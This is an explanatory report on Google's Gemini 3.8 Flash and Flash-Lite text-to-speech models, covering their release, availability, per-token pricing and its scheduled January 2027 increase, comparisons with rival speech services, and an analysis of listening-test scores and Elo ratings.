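# Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS: price, quality, speed and uses

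## The two models and their release

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS together on 23 September 2026. Both are text-to-speech (TTS) models, which read written text aloud in a synthetic voice, and both belong to Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Google sells the more expensive Flash TTS for expressive and creative work such as audiobooks and game characters. The cheaper Flash-Lite TTS is for producing speech in bulk and for voice agents, which are programs that hold a spoken conversation, for example on a customer service line. Google also has a text model named Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in this report "Flash" and "Flash-Lite" on their own mean the two speech models.

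### How text becomes speech

A developer's program sends text to the model and receives audio through an interface called an API. Each request contains the words to speak, a choice of voice and, optionally, directions for the delivery. Some directions cover a whole passage. *Improving Gemini Text-to-Speech models for better control and capabilities* (Solovyev, 2025) gives the example of a mystery storyteller who starts out nervous and speeds up into excitement and relief. Other directions are placed in the text at the word where they apply, so a speaker can change expression in the middle of a sentence. *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* (Meshram and Gubin, 2026) introduced these as "audio tags". According to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026), scripts for the 3.8 models can also call for laughs, sighs and interjections like "mhm", and can include a scene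 for two speakers.

The model turns this input into audio tokens, the unit Google uses to bill for generated sound. Each second of sound takes 25 tokens, so a ten-minute chapter takes 15,000. The program can receive the sound all at once when the model finishes, or stream it, so that the first pieces arrive while the model is still generating the rest.

A text-to-speech (TTS) model reads aloud the text it is given and does not decide what to say. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS preview*, the specification page for the model that came just before these two, lists text as the only input and audio as the only output. It marks web search, calls to outside programs and "thinking" (working through a problem before answering) as unsupported. Anyone who wants a spoken answer to a question must first get the answer as text from somewhere else.

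Each of Google's Live models takes in a caller's speech and produces the spoken reply itself, which Google describes as "audio-to-audio". Google released Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking on 15 September, eight days before the speech models came out. The model card (Google's standard fact sheet) for an older Live model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, lists audio, images, video and text as inputs, and audio and text as outputs (Google DeepMind, 2026).

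A TTS model can still take part in a live conversation as the last stage of a cascade, in which one model transcribes the caller, another writes the reply, and the TTS model speaks it. Google has models for the other two stages, having released its Gemini 3.5 Transcribe models on 26 August and the text model Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. Unlike a Live model, which supplies words and voice together, a cascade lets the developer choose which model writes the words and inspect them before anyone hears them.

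### The announcement

Rechis and Cowen (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*, introduced the two models on Wednesday 23 September as "our most expressive audio models yet". The Gemini API changelog lists both models under 22 September, a day earlier. Constantin wrote on 23 September that the rollout was starting that day.

In its changelog, Google describes Flash as the "flagship creative TTS model" and advertises its studio-grade voices, nuanced acting, regional dialects and stability over long scripts. It describes Flash-Lite as a "fast, cost-efficient TTS model" for high-volume production and cascaded voice agents.

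Google's other descriptions divide the models' uses slightly differently. On its product page, *Speech generation*, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, recommends Flash for designing voices and for two-speaker dialogue. It recommends Flash-Lite for "everyday audio generation", such as video dubbing and podcasts, and doesn't mention voice agents there. Constantin, relying on what Google had announced, listed podcasts as a use for Flash, which suggests that Google sees considerable overlap between the models. Deutscher (2026), in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models*, described the choice more simply, with Flash-Lite for cost and speed and Flash for better audio at a higher price. Listening tests are needed to establish whether Flash's audio is better.

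### Earlier Gemini speech models

Google had offered a fast speech model alongside a higher-quality one before. Its first pair in the Gemini API, 2.5 Flash TTS and 2.5 Pro TTS, came out as previews on 20 May 2025 and could voice one or two speakers. Google replaced both with improved previews that December, when Solovyev described Flash as "optimized for low latency", meaning a short delay before the response, and Pro as "optimized for quality". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Text-to-Speech* recommends Pro for long-form content, professional narration and complex creative work, nearly the same uses Google now recommends for 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud, the company's computing service for businesses, also offered a Flash-Lite speech model in preview, which its *Cloud TTS release notes* list with Pro and Flash in the entry for 11 December 2025.

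The next generation was a single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, which Google launched on 15 April 2026. It had audio tags and supported more than 70 languages, up from 24 in the December models. Google added streaming on 17 June. The Decoder described the model as a preview, open to developers through the Gemini API, to companies through Google's Vertex AI platform and to office users through the video editor Google Vids. It still had "preview" in its name in September, when Google released its successors.

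| Release in the Gemini API | Faster or cheaper version | Higher-quality version | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, updated December 2025 | 2.5 Flash TTS | 2.5 Pro TTS | 24 (December) |
| April 2026 | 3.1 Flash TTS, the only model | none | more than 70 |
| September 2026 | 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | 3.8 Flash TTS | more than 100 |

In 2025 "Flash" meant the quick model, but since September 2026 it has meant the flagship. Google built Flash-Lite, not Flash, to replace 3.1 Flash TTS, so a developer who upgrades by only changing "3.1" to "3.8" and dropping "preview" from the model's name ends up on the more expensive of the two new models. New customers probably can't use the oldest pair either, because on 18 September Google restricted its 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. The notice makes no exception for speech, though the replacements it lists are text models, so Google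 may not have had speech in mind.

### Where the models run, and whether they are finished products

Developers can use both models through the Gemini API, Google AI Studio, and Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Programs can call the models directly through the API, while AI Studio is a website where people can try out voices and directions before writing any code. Google also uses the models in its own Gemini Notebook and Google Vids, according to *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026).

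The models were available immediately through the Gemini API and AI Studio, but accounts of the third route differ. Deutscher wrote on release day that the models were available through Google's cloud platform. 杨 wrote in *谷歌将文本转语音并入Gemini模型家族*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that support in the enterprise API was still to come.

Google's own pages are also inconsistent about whether the models are finished. On 30 November 2026, Google Cloud's price list had "(Preview)" next to both names, a label for products that are open for use but may still change. On 20 November, the DeepMind product page had listed both as "General availability" (GA), the label for what Google elsewhere in its changelog calls "stable, production-ready versions". The difference matters to businesses deciding whether to offer a model to their customers.

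Both models have been generally available in the Gemini API since 22 September, according to its changelog. They became generally available on Google Cloud on 26 October, both at the platform's global location and in its US and EU regions, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. These dated entries are more reliable than a label on a price list, which stays until somebody edits it. The likeliest explanation is that the models were in preview on Google Cloud before 26 October and that nobody had updated the price list five weeks later.

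The preview label on the price list is probably out of date, because it appears beside the models' names, but it could refer to features that are still in preview on Google Cloud. The price list mentions two of these in its description of Flash. Voice design creates a synthetic voice from a written description, and voice replication, also known as voice cloning, copies a real person's voice from a short recording. In the October note, Google Cloud kept both in preview while it moved the models to general availability. On 13 November it added voice remixing, which makes a new voice by altering an existing one, also in preview.

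The status of custom voices in the Gemini API is less clear. Google announced voice design and voice replication in the same entry that made the models generally available, and gave them no separate status. But the address for the part of the API that manages voices begins with "v1beta", and Google says features in that channel "may be under development". A company that uses a ready-made voice can rely on either route, but Google may still change how custom voices work, which is a risk for a company that builds its product around one.

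### What Google has disclosed about their construction

Google has published much more about the models' uses than about how it built them. The Google DeepMind product page gives one set of technical figures for both models, a limit of 8K tokens of input and 64K tokens of output per request. At 25 tokens per second of audio, the output limit is about 43 minutes. The older 2.5 Pro TTS and 3.1 Flash TTS were limited to 16,384 tokens, or about 11 minutes.

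The input limit has barely changed. Google Cloud estimates about four characters per token for an older Gemini generation. At that rate, 8K tokens hold about 32,000 characters, or roughly 5,500 English words, which would take an ordinary narrator 35 to 40 minutes to read. Any directions in the text count toward the limit. Constantin mentions long-form audio lasting hours, which a developer would presumably have to produce over several requests.

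The product page and changelog do not give either model's size, architecture or training data, or explain how the two models are related. Google could have trained them separately, or made Flash-Lite by training a smaller network to imitate Flash. Either would fit the published descriptions. The product page refers readers to a model card for each model, but Google's cards for related models tend to give little detail about architecture. The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live names Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying model and refers readers to that model's card for its architecture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for the text model, does the same with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

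The speech models may be versions of the text model Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the shared name is weak evidence of that, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also has "Flash" in its name and is built on a Pro model. The text model Gemini 3.8 Flash takes in up to a million tokens of text, images, audio and video, and outputs only text. 杨 takes the common naming as a sign that speech and text models now share a release pipeline. That may well be right about Google's schedule, but it wouldn't show what the networks have in common.

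It is reasonable to guess that Flash-Lite is the smaller network, since Google describes it as faster and charges less for it, and smaller networks need less computation for each token. But speed also depends on the hardware and software that run a model, and price is partly a commercial decision. Google will double the price of both models on 1 January 2027, for reasons unrelated to how they are built.

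## What each model costs

Google charges for the text a developer sends and the audio the model returns, and audio makes up nearly all of the bill. According to Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing*, text costs the same on both models, while audio costs 1.5 times as much on Flash as on Flash-Lite. Google will double all these prices on 1 January 2027.

| Model and period | Text input, per million tokens | Audio output, per million tokens | Audio, per minute | Audio, per hour |
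|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $0.50 | $9 | $0.0135 | $0.81 |
| Flash-Lite, until 31 December 2026 | $0.50 | $6 | $0.009 | $0.54 |
| Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1 | $18 | $0.027 | $1.62 |
| Flash-Lite, from 1 January 2027 | $1 | $12 | $0.018 | $1.08 |

### From tokens to minutes and hours

The last two columns follow from the rate of 25 audio tokens per second. A minute of speech is 25 × 60 = 1,500 tokens and an hour is 90,000, so a million tokens is a little over 11 hours of speech. Until 31 December, a million tokens cost $9 on Flash, so a minute costs 1,500 ÷ 1,000,000 × $9 = $0.0135, or about 1.4 cents. At Flash-Lite's price of $6, a minute costs 0.9 cents.

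Google uses the same conversion for its Live models, charging $12 per million tokens of audio output and giving the equivalent as $0.018 a minute. Flash-Lite will cost the same from January.

The bill depends on the length of the recording, so a slow reading of a script costs more than a fast one. At 150 words a minute, a 1,500-word script lasts ten minutes and costs 13.5 cents on Flash until 31 December. At 120 words a minute, it lasts twelve and a half minutes and costs about 17 cents. Pauses, laughs and sighs also add to the length. Flash and Flash-Lite may read at different speeds, so the difference in cost for a given script could be somewhat larger or smaller than the difference in list prices. Flash-Lite would have to take 50% longer than Flash to lose its price advantage, which seems unlikely for ordinary reading.

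Retakes are more likely to erase the saving from using Flash-Lite, because developers pay for the tokens a model generates, including those in unused takes. Three takes on Flash-Lite cost the same as two takes of the same length on Flash, both before and after the January increase. If a demanding script regularly needs more takes on Flash-Lite, the saving can disappear, even before counting the time someone spends listening to them.

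### The cost of the text

For its transcription models, Google estimates that a minute of speech corresponds to 175 text tokens. At that rate, the text for an hour of speech costs about half a cent on either speech model until 31 December, while the audio costs 81 cents on Flash and 54 cents on Flash-Lite. The text therefore adds about 0.6% to the cost of the audio on Flash and 1% on Flash-Lite. Text and audio prices will both double in January, so these percentages will stay the same.

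Even for a request of the maximum size, nearly all of the cost is for sound. Until 31 December, 8,000 tokens of text cost 0.4 cents, while 64,000 tokens of sound cost about 58 cents on Flash and 38 cents on Flash-Lite.

Text adds noticeably to the cost when a developer sends long directions with very short lines. Suppose a game studio attaches 500 tokens of directions to a five-second line, which is perhaps 15 tokens of text and produces 125 tokens of audio. Until 31 December, the audio costs 0.075 cents on Flash-Lite and the text about 0.026 cents, so text makes up a quarter of the bill. On Flash it makes up a little under a fifth. The studio could reduce that share by putting several lines in one request, so that it pays for the directions once.

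### The January increase

The lower prices look like a temporary half-price offer, like the one Google made on an older text model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. In August 2026 that model cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Google later halved both prices until 31 December, and the August prices are due to return on 1 January. Google has the same arrangement for the text models 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. The new speech models have no earlier price to return to, but their prices are also due to double on 1 January. The January prices are therefore the better basis for budgeting a product that will run through 2027.

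Google lists a single audio price for its Live models and no change for January. Speech from Flash-Lite costs half as much per minute as speech from a Live model until the end of the year, and will cost the same afterwards. The total cost of a voice agent also depends on the models that process the user's speech and write the replies.

For somebody with finished scripts, when they generate the audio matters more than which model they choose. Until 31 December, Flash costs $9 per million audio tokens, less than the $12 Flash-Lite will cost from 1 January. A publisher would pay $810 to generate 1,000 hours of speech on Flash in December, $1,080 on Flash-Lite in January, or $1,620 on Flash in January. Generating early only helps with text that already exists and won't change much. A voice agent can generate stock phrases such as greetings in advance, but not its other replies.

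Flash will still cost 1.5 times as much as Flash-Lite in January, but the difference will double from 27 to 54 cents per hour of speech. At ten hours a month, choosing Flash-Lite saves $2.70 a month until 31 December and $5.40 from January, which is hardly enough to justify a worse voice. At 10,000 hours a month, it saves $5,400 a month from January, enough to make it worth testing carefully whether listeners can tell the difference.

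### Free use and discounts

Google Cloud offers no free allowance for any Gemini speech model. The Gemini API has a free tier that gives limited access to certain models with no charge for input or output, but Google uses free-tier customers' content to improve its products. It doesn't use paying customers' content this way, so a company with a confidential script has a reason to pay even for a small job.

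In August the free tier included Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. That suggests the new models may be included too, but Google decides free access separately for each model.

The biggest discount on the Gemini API is for batch processing, in which a developer submits many requests together and collects the results later. Google advertises a 50% discount in its general terms, and it applied the full discount to 3.1 Flash TTS, which in August cost $0.50 per million text tokens and $10 per million audio tokens in batch mode. But the Live and transcription models have only standard prices, so a developer whose budget depends on the discount would need to confirm that it covers the particular speech model.

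If Google sets batch prices for the new models as it did for 3.1 Flash TTS, audio will cost $4.50 per million tokens on Flash and $3 on Flash-Lite until 31 December, and $9 and $6 from January. In both periods, developers who can wait for results would pay less for Flash, the flagship model, in batch than for Flash-Lite at the standard rate.

The standard prices are probably the same through the Gemini API and Google Cloud, as they were for 3.1 Flash TTS ($1 for text and $20 for audio). Large customers may pay less through either, because Google offers volume discounts to enterprises and organizations can ask Google Cloud for a custom quote.

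### Price per million characters

Many companies charge for speech by the character of text, which makes their prices hard to compare with Google's. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, converts every model's price to a per-character rate. Its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* assumes a reading speed of 150 words, or about 825 characters, a minute. At that speed, a million characters make 1,212 minutes of speech, a little over 20 hours.

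Until 31 December, converting a million characters of text to speech costs about $16.50 on Flash and $11 on Flash-Lite. From January, it will cost about $33 and $22. The current totals include 1,212 minutes of audio, at $16.36 on Flash and $10.91 on Flash-Lite, and 12.5 cents for the text, which is roughly 250,000 tokens at four characters each.

These are standard rates. The prices that Artificial Analysis publishes can be much lower because it uses the batch price for models billed by the token. For 3.1 Flash TTS at its August rates, this gives about $18 per million characters, while a developer using the model on demand would have paid nearly $37. If the same discount applies to the 3.8 models, this method will give about $16.50 for Flash and $11 for Flash-Lite from January. Those figures match the standard prices of 2026, so a reader comparing the two could easily conclude that prices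 had not changed.

The method can also understate other companies' prices. For a subscription plan, Artificial Analysis assumes the customer uses 80% of what the plan includes. A customer who uses only 40% pays twice the published figure for each character. Google bills by token, so customers don't pay for speech they don't use, which helps anyone whose needs vary a lot from month to month.

Slower reading also raises the cost. At 120 words a minute, a million characters on Flash cost about $20.60 until 31 December instead of $16.50. A service that charges by the character costs the same at any reading speed, so it is better suited to slow material such as meditation recordings, while Google's pricing favours rapid speech.

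The conversion also only works for English and languages written in a similar way. Each character in Japanese and Chinese represents more speech, so the same per-character price buys more minutes of audio. At 300 characters a minute, for example, a service charging $30 per million characters would cost 0.9 cents a minute. That equals Flash-Lite's price until 31 December and is half its price from January. In English, the same service costs more than Flash-Lite in both periods.

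### Google's other speech models

Both new models are cheaper than 3.1 Flash TTS, which Google Cloud lists at $20 per million audio tokens, or $1.80 per hour of audio. Audio from Flash-Lite, Google's intended replacement for 3.1 Flash TTS, costs 70% less until 31 December and 40% less from January. Audio from Flash costs 55% less this year and 10% less from January. A developer who switches to Flash by mistake because of the similar name might not notice this year, since the bill will still fall by more than half.

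Customers who ran 3.1 Flash TTS in batch paid $10 per million audio tokens in August, but Flash-Lite's standard rate will be $12 from January. They will save money by upgrading only if they get a batch discount on the new model too.

The older 2.5 Flash TTS costs $10 per million audio tokens, or 90 cents per hour of audio. Both new models are cheaper until 31 December. From January, 2.5 Flash TTS will be the cheapest of Google's token-billed speech models, a sixth cheaper than the new Flash-Lite TTS, though Google's restrictions on the 2.5 generation probably keep new customers from using it. Google Cloud also lists a preview of 2.5 Flash-Lite TTS at $10. Both 2.5 Pro TTS and 3.1 Flash TTS cost $20.

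Google also sells a separate family of voices, Chirp 3: HD, for $30 per million characters, or about $1.49 per hour of audio at the reading speed that Artificial Analysis assumes. Until 31 December, that is nearly twice the price of Flash. From January, Flash will cost about 10% more than Chirp at that speed, and the same as Chirp at around 165 words a minute.

Chirp comes with a million free characters a month, about 20 hours of speech, so it is cheaper for small users. Until 31 December, Flash-Lite is cheaper only above roughly 1.6 million characters a month, or 32 hours. From January that threshold rises to about 3.8 million characters, or 76 hours. Google Cloud counts spaces, line breaks and nearly all markup tags as characters, so heavily marked-up scripts have higher character counts.

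Google's oldest voices, Standard and WaveNet, are cheaper still. They cost $4 per million characters, about 20 cents an hour, after four million free characters a month. That makes them much cheaper than either new model for uses where expression hardly matters, such as train announcements and spoken error messages. Google's older Studio voices cost $160 per million characters, nearly five times what Flash will cost in January.

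Google Cloud charges $60 per million characters for Instant custom voice, which copies a particular person's voice. That is twice the Chirp rate. Google lists no separate charge for custom voices on the 3.8 models. If it bills them at the ordinary token rates, a cloned voice on Flash will cost about a quarter as much as Instant custom voice until January, and a little over half as much after that.

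### Rival companies' prices

Google's new models are mid-priced for English speech. The rival prices below are from April 2026, except for Kokoro's. The Google prices are standard rates, converted at 825 characters a minute.

| Model | Price per million characters | When the price applies |
|---|---|---|
| Kokoro 82M v1.0, on Replicate | $0.65 | current listing |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | $11 | until 31 December 2026 |
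| OpenAI TTS-1 | $15 | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | $16.50 | until 31 December 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | $22 | from 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI TTS-1 HD | $30 | April 2026 |
| Deepgram Aura-2 | $30 | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | $33 | from 1 January 2027 |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | $60 | April 2026 |

The April figures come from VoiceRadar's *Google ships Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS with 200 audio tags* and are only a rough guide. VoiceRadar's price for Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS differs from Google's own, so its other prices may contain errors too. The figures are also several months old, and ElevenLabs, for example, now has newer models such as Eleven v4.

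If those prices still hold, the January increase will take Flash-Lite from cheaper than OpenAI's basic model to almost 50% more expensive. Flash now costs little more than half as much as Deepgram or OpenAI's HD model, but will then cost slightly more than either. Both Google models will still be much cheaper than ElevenLabs.

Neither Google model is priced near the bottom of the market. The cheapest model in Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* is Kokoro, a small open model which the hosting company Replicate offers for $0.65 per million characters. Flash-Lite costs about 17 times as much until 31 December and will cost 34 times as much from January.

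Artificial Analysis also highlights models with especially good quality for their price, meaning that few alternatives are both cheaper and better. Its three examples are Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus, StepFun's StepAudio 3 TTS and Speechify's Simba 3.5. None is from Google, even though Artificial Analysis uses batch prices, which tends to favour companies that offer a batch discount.

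## How good each model sounds

Published listening tests only weakly support Deutscher's claim that Flash has better audio. In tests by the voice company Hume AI, Flash scores slightly higher than Flash-Lite on every measure for which Google gives both scores. In blind votes on the site Voice Arena, listeners preferred Flash in four languages and Flash-Lite in three, including English. The gap is large only in Japanese, where Flash is ahead.

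### Hume AI's tests

Google DeepMind's page for the new models includes these results from tests by Hume AI, which evaluates other companies' voice models. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | Flash | Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash TTS | Best rival in Google's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.920 | 0.914 | 0.783 | 0.840 (Cartesia Sonic 3.6) |
| Human-like variation | 4.58 | 4.51 | 3.95 | 5.00 (Eleven v3) |
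| Two speakers | 4.14 | 4.10 | 3.60 | 3.85 (Eleven v3) |
| Style tags | 4.34 | 4.32 | 4.31 | 4.15 (Inworld TTS-2) |

The overall score combines reliability with expressiveness. "Human-like variation" measures whether a voice changes between conversation turns about as much as a person's would, so a voice loses points for varying too little or too much. The style tag test covers single directions placed in the text.

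Flash scores 0.006 higher overall than Flash-Lite, while Flash-Lite scores 0.131 higher than 3.1 Flash TTS, the model it replaces. The two-speaker scores show a similar pattern, with a gap of 0.04 between the new models and 0.50 between Flash-Lite and the old one. On style tags, all three Gemini models score within 0.03 of each other, so neither new model offers much improvement there.

ElevenLabs does best on human-like variation. Its Eleven v3 scores 5.00 and the conversational version 4.97, well ahead of both Google models. But their overall scores are only 0.706 and 0.769, probably because they lose points for reliability. A producer who checks every recording and can throw away bad takes might still choose them.

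Google gives no error margins for these scores and doesn't say how many people listened. Flash's four small leads are some evidence that it is slightly better, but weaker evidence than four independent leads would be, because the overall score presumably overlaps with the other three.

Hume AI itself is sceptical of overall scores. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes the company's benchmark of more than 40 voice models, which includes 785,000 human ratings of text-to-speech. No system made the top five in all eight groups of abilities. Google doesn't say whether its figures come from this benchmark. Hume AI also compared automated judges with trained listeners and found that they agreed most on clear-cut matters such as pronunciation, and least on whether a voice suited an acting role or kept a consistent identity. If software did any of the judging in the tests Google cites, the scores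 would be least reliable on acting and stability, which are Flash's advertised strengths.

Hume AI also tests voice design, and Google gives scores for Flash and two rivals but not for Flash-Lite. Flash scores 71.4 overall in English, against 70.8 for ElevenLabs and 69.8 for Inworld, nearly a three-way tie. Its multilingual lead is also modest, at 3.82 against 3.65 and 3.57. Its clear advantage is in accents, where it scores 60.8 against 45.4 for ElevenLabs and 35.8 for Inworld. But when the description specifies a single voice quality, Flash comes last of the three, with 74.6 against 76.6 for ElevenLabs and 76.3 for Inworld. A studio therefore has a better reason to choose Flash for a particular accent than for a particular tone of voice.

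### Google's connection to Hume AI

Google says its models came first and second in tests by Hume AI, which is a business partner of Google. Alan Cowen, who wrote Google's announcement of the new models with Leland Rechis, co-founded Hume AI and was its chief executive until January 2026. He moved to Google after the two companies signed a technology licensing agreement, according to HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026). Several Hume AI engineers went with him to Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026), which cites Wired.

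Hume AI also has a commercial interest in the AI laboratories whose models it ranks, because it offers them custom evaluations and human preference data to help improve their models. A laboratory that trained a model on such data would probably do well in Hume AI's tests, even if other listeners noticed less improvement. There is no evidence that Google did this with the 3.8 models, but it now employs people who know Hume AI's methods well.

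This is a reason to give less weight to Google's lead over its rivals, especially where the lead is small, as in voice design (0.6 points), though it doesn't show that the scores are wrong. The connection matters less for the choice between Flash and Flash-Lite, because Google makes both. But Google still has an interest in the more expensive model coming first, and it chose which measures to publish.

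### Blind votes in Voice Arena

In Voice Arena, listeners hear two unnamed models read the same sentence and pick the better one. The site turns these votes into an Elo rating for each model. Elo ratings come from chess, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) applied them to chatbots using the same kind of blind vote.

Only the gap between two ratings matters. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the share of votes that A should win against B is

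1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)).

Two models with equal ratings are each expected to get half the votes. In English, Flash-Lite leads Flash by 26 points, 1087 to 1061, so its expected share is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−26/400)), or about 54%. In Japanese, Flash leads by 80 points, which gives it about 61%.

The table applies the formula to all seven languages for which Google DeepMind gives ratings.

| Language | Flash | Flash-Lite | Leader and gap | Leader's expected share | Next best model in Google's table |
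|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1061 | 1087 | Flash-Lite by 26 | 54% | Sonic 3.6, 1068 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1104 | 1134 | Flash-Lite by 30 | 54% | 3.1 Flash TTS, 1094 |
| Vietnamese | 1135 | 1156 | Flash-Lite by 21 | 53% | 3.1 Flash TTS, 1099 |
| Japanese | 1232 | 1152 | Flash by 80 | 61% | 3.1 Flash TTS, 1148 |
| Hindi | 1106 | 1076 | Flash by 30 | 54% | Sonic 3.6, 1104 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 1204 | 1181 | Flash by 23 | 53% | 3.1 Flash TTS, 1135 |
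| Mexican Spanish | 1152 | 1146 | Flash by 6 | 51% | 3.1 Flash TTS, 1092 |

Flash leads Flash-Lite by an average of 9 points across the seven languages, which corresponds to about 51% of votes. Without Japanese, Flash-Lite leads by an average of 3 points.

In English, Flash is rated slightly below Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 and only 10 points above 3.1 Flash TTS. In Hindi, Flash-Lite is rated 10 points below 3.1 Flash TTS, the model Google built it to replace, so companies that switch may not get better Hindi audio.

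### How far to trust the Voice Arena ratings

Google publishes no error margins with these ratings. VoiceArena's own analysis, *What 44,000 Human Votes Reveal About Where Text-to-Speech Models Actually Fail* (2026), dates from June, before the 3.8 models came out. It covers all of Google's seven languages except Spanish, and gives counts of wins, losses and ties but no error margins. It is signed only "VoiceArena Research" and names no company or funder, so readers can't check whether the operator has ties to any of the companies it ranks.

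The number of comparisons still allows a rough estimate of the margin of error. By June, 3.1 Flash TTS had been in 12,737 comparisons, or about 2,100 per language. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, which does give margins, a model with about 2,100 votes in August had a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. The gap between two such models has a margin of about 20 points, because both ratings are uncertain.

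If the 3.8 ratings are about as precise, Flash's lead in Japanese is real and Mexican Spanish is a tie. The other five gaps, of 21 to 30 points, barely exceed the margin of error. The models were new when Google published their ratings, so they may well have had fewer votes than that. If so, chance could explain any of those five gaps.

Even a real gap of this size is hard to hear. In June, Voice Arena listeners called a tie in 40% of comparisons. If the site counts a tie as half a vote for each model, 100 English comparisons between the new models would give about 34 wins for Flash-Lite, 26 for Flash and 40 ties. In Japanese, there would be about 41 wins for Flash, 19 for Flash-Lite and 40 ties.

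The 26-point gap might also come mostly from the choice of voice, if Voice Arena used a more pleasant English voice for Flash-Lite.

Listeners could also mark defects in each clip, and VoiceArena found that wrong words hurt a clip's chances of winning far more than small blemishes did. Clips marked for severe mispronunciation won only 5% of the time, those with added words 8%, those with mild mispronunciation 18%, and those with no marked defects 45%. Defects were most common in customer support sentences, which are full of booking references and flight numbers. A model can therefore gain many votes just by reading accurately, which would help explain how a cheaper model could match a more expressive one.

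### Artificial Analysis' arenas and pronunciation test

Artificial Analysis runs two speech arenas. In the Provider Voice Arena, each model uses voices supplied by its maker, normally eight, with two for each combination of gender and accent (US or UK). In the Controlled Voice Arena, all the models copy the same professionally recorded voices, so a listener's preference for one speaker's voice over another's doesn't affect the result. The first arena is more relevant to developers who will use a ready-made voice, and the second to those who will replicate a real person's voice.

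Most of the votes come from a paid panel that never sees the models' names. Panel members for the English arenas are native speakers living in the US or UK. The company doesn't allow ties, and it equalizes the loudness of the clips because listeners might otherwise favour the louder one. It says it takes no payment from model makers for listings or good results. These practices, together with its error margins, make its ratings better evidence than those from Hume AI or Voice Arena.

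Its pronunciation test doesn't ask which clip sounds nicer. Every model reads the same difficult English sentences in a single US voice, and at least three reviewers judge nearly every clip. They mark whether the model read each difficult part naturally and correctly, and the score is the share of "yes" answers among all the "yes" and "no" answers. The sentences test four things:

- words whose pronunciation depends on the meaning, such as "wound"
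- shorthand, such as a height in feet and inches or a Roman numeral
- exact sequences, such as email addresses and file names
- names and other single terms, such as "Arkansas"

At launch, Flash ranked first for pronunciation and second in the Provider Voice Arena. Those ranks compare it with other companies' models, and don't show whether it is better than Flash-Lite, or by how much. The pronunciation result is encouraging for scripts with many names and numbers, but it covers only English.

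Flash's competitors have since improved. In early August, Speechify's Simba 3.2 led the Artificial Analysis ranking with a rating of 1229. In late November, Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus led with 1349. If the scale hasn't changed, listeners would choose the November leader over the August one about two times in three. That gap is much larger than any between Flash and Flash-Lite in Voice Arena, so a buyer who cares mainly about how English speech sounds should also try other companies' models.

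In April, Meshram and Gubin of Google cited 3.1 Flash TTS's rating of 1,211 on this leaderboard as evidence of the model's quality. On the product page for the new models, Google cites Hume AI and Voice Arena instead, perhaps because it preferred tests in which its models came first.

### Price and quality in earlier models

A cheaper Gemini speech model has beaten a more expensive one before. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in August, the preview of 2.5 Flash-Lite TTS scored 1,074, 2.5 Flash TTS scored 1,037 and 2.5 Pro TTS scored 1,032, based on votes by English listeners who heard short clips. The margins of error were 12 or 13 points, so Flash-Lite's lead over the other two was probably real. Its 42-point lead over Pro meant it would win about 56% of votes between the two, although Pro's audio cost twice as much.

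The same leaderboard also covers the alternatives priced earlier in this report. The last column gives the share of votes that 3.1 Flash TTS would win against each one.

| Model | Elo rating, August 2026 | Expected share for 3.1 Flash TTS |
|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2 | 1,229 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1,212 | – |
| Eleven v3 | 1,173 | 56% |
| OpenAI TTS-1 HD | 1,102 | 65% |
| OpenAI TTS-1 | 1,083 | 68% |
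| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 1,081 | 68% |
| Kokoro 82M v1.0 | 1,055 | 71% |
| Google Chirp 3: HD | 1,051 | 72% |
| Google WaveNet | 902 | 86% |

Price is a poor guide to quality here. Kokoro, which costs less than a dollar per million characters, scores level with Google's Chirp 3: HD, which costs $30. OpenAI's TTS-1 HD costs twice as much as TTS-1 and scores 19 points higher, which equates to winning about 53% of votes between the two. Google's old WaveNet voices are cheap and sound poor.

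High ratings in these tests don't necessarily mean that a voice sounds human. *AI voices beat humans on emotion in Askable benchmark* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the research company Askable Labs had 300 people compare nine speech models with recordings from real interviews. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 1101 and the human recordings 1045, so listeners would choose the synthetic voice about 58% of the time. They cared more about whether the emotion fitted the words than about whether the speaker sounded like a person. People hesitate and mumble in interviews, which makes their loss to a polished synthetic voice less surprising. A comparison with professional narrators would be a harder test, and more relevant to audiobooks.

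### What short clips leave out

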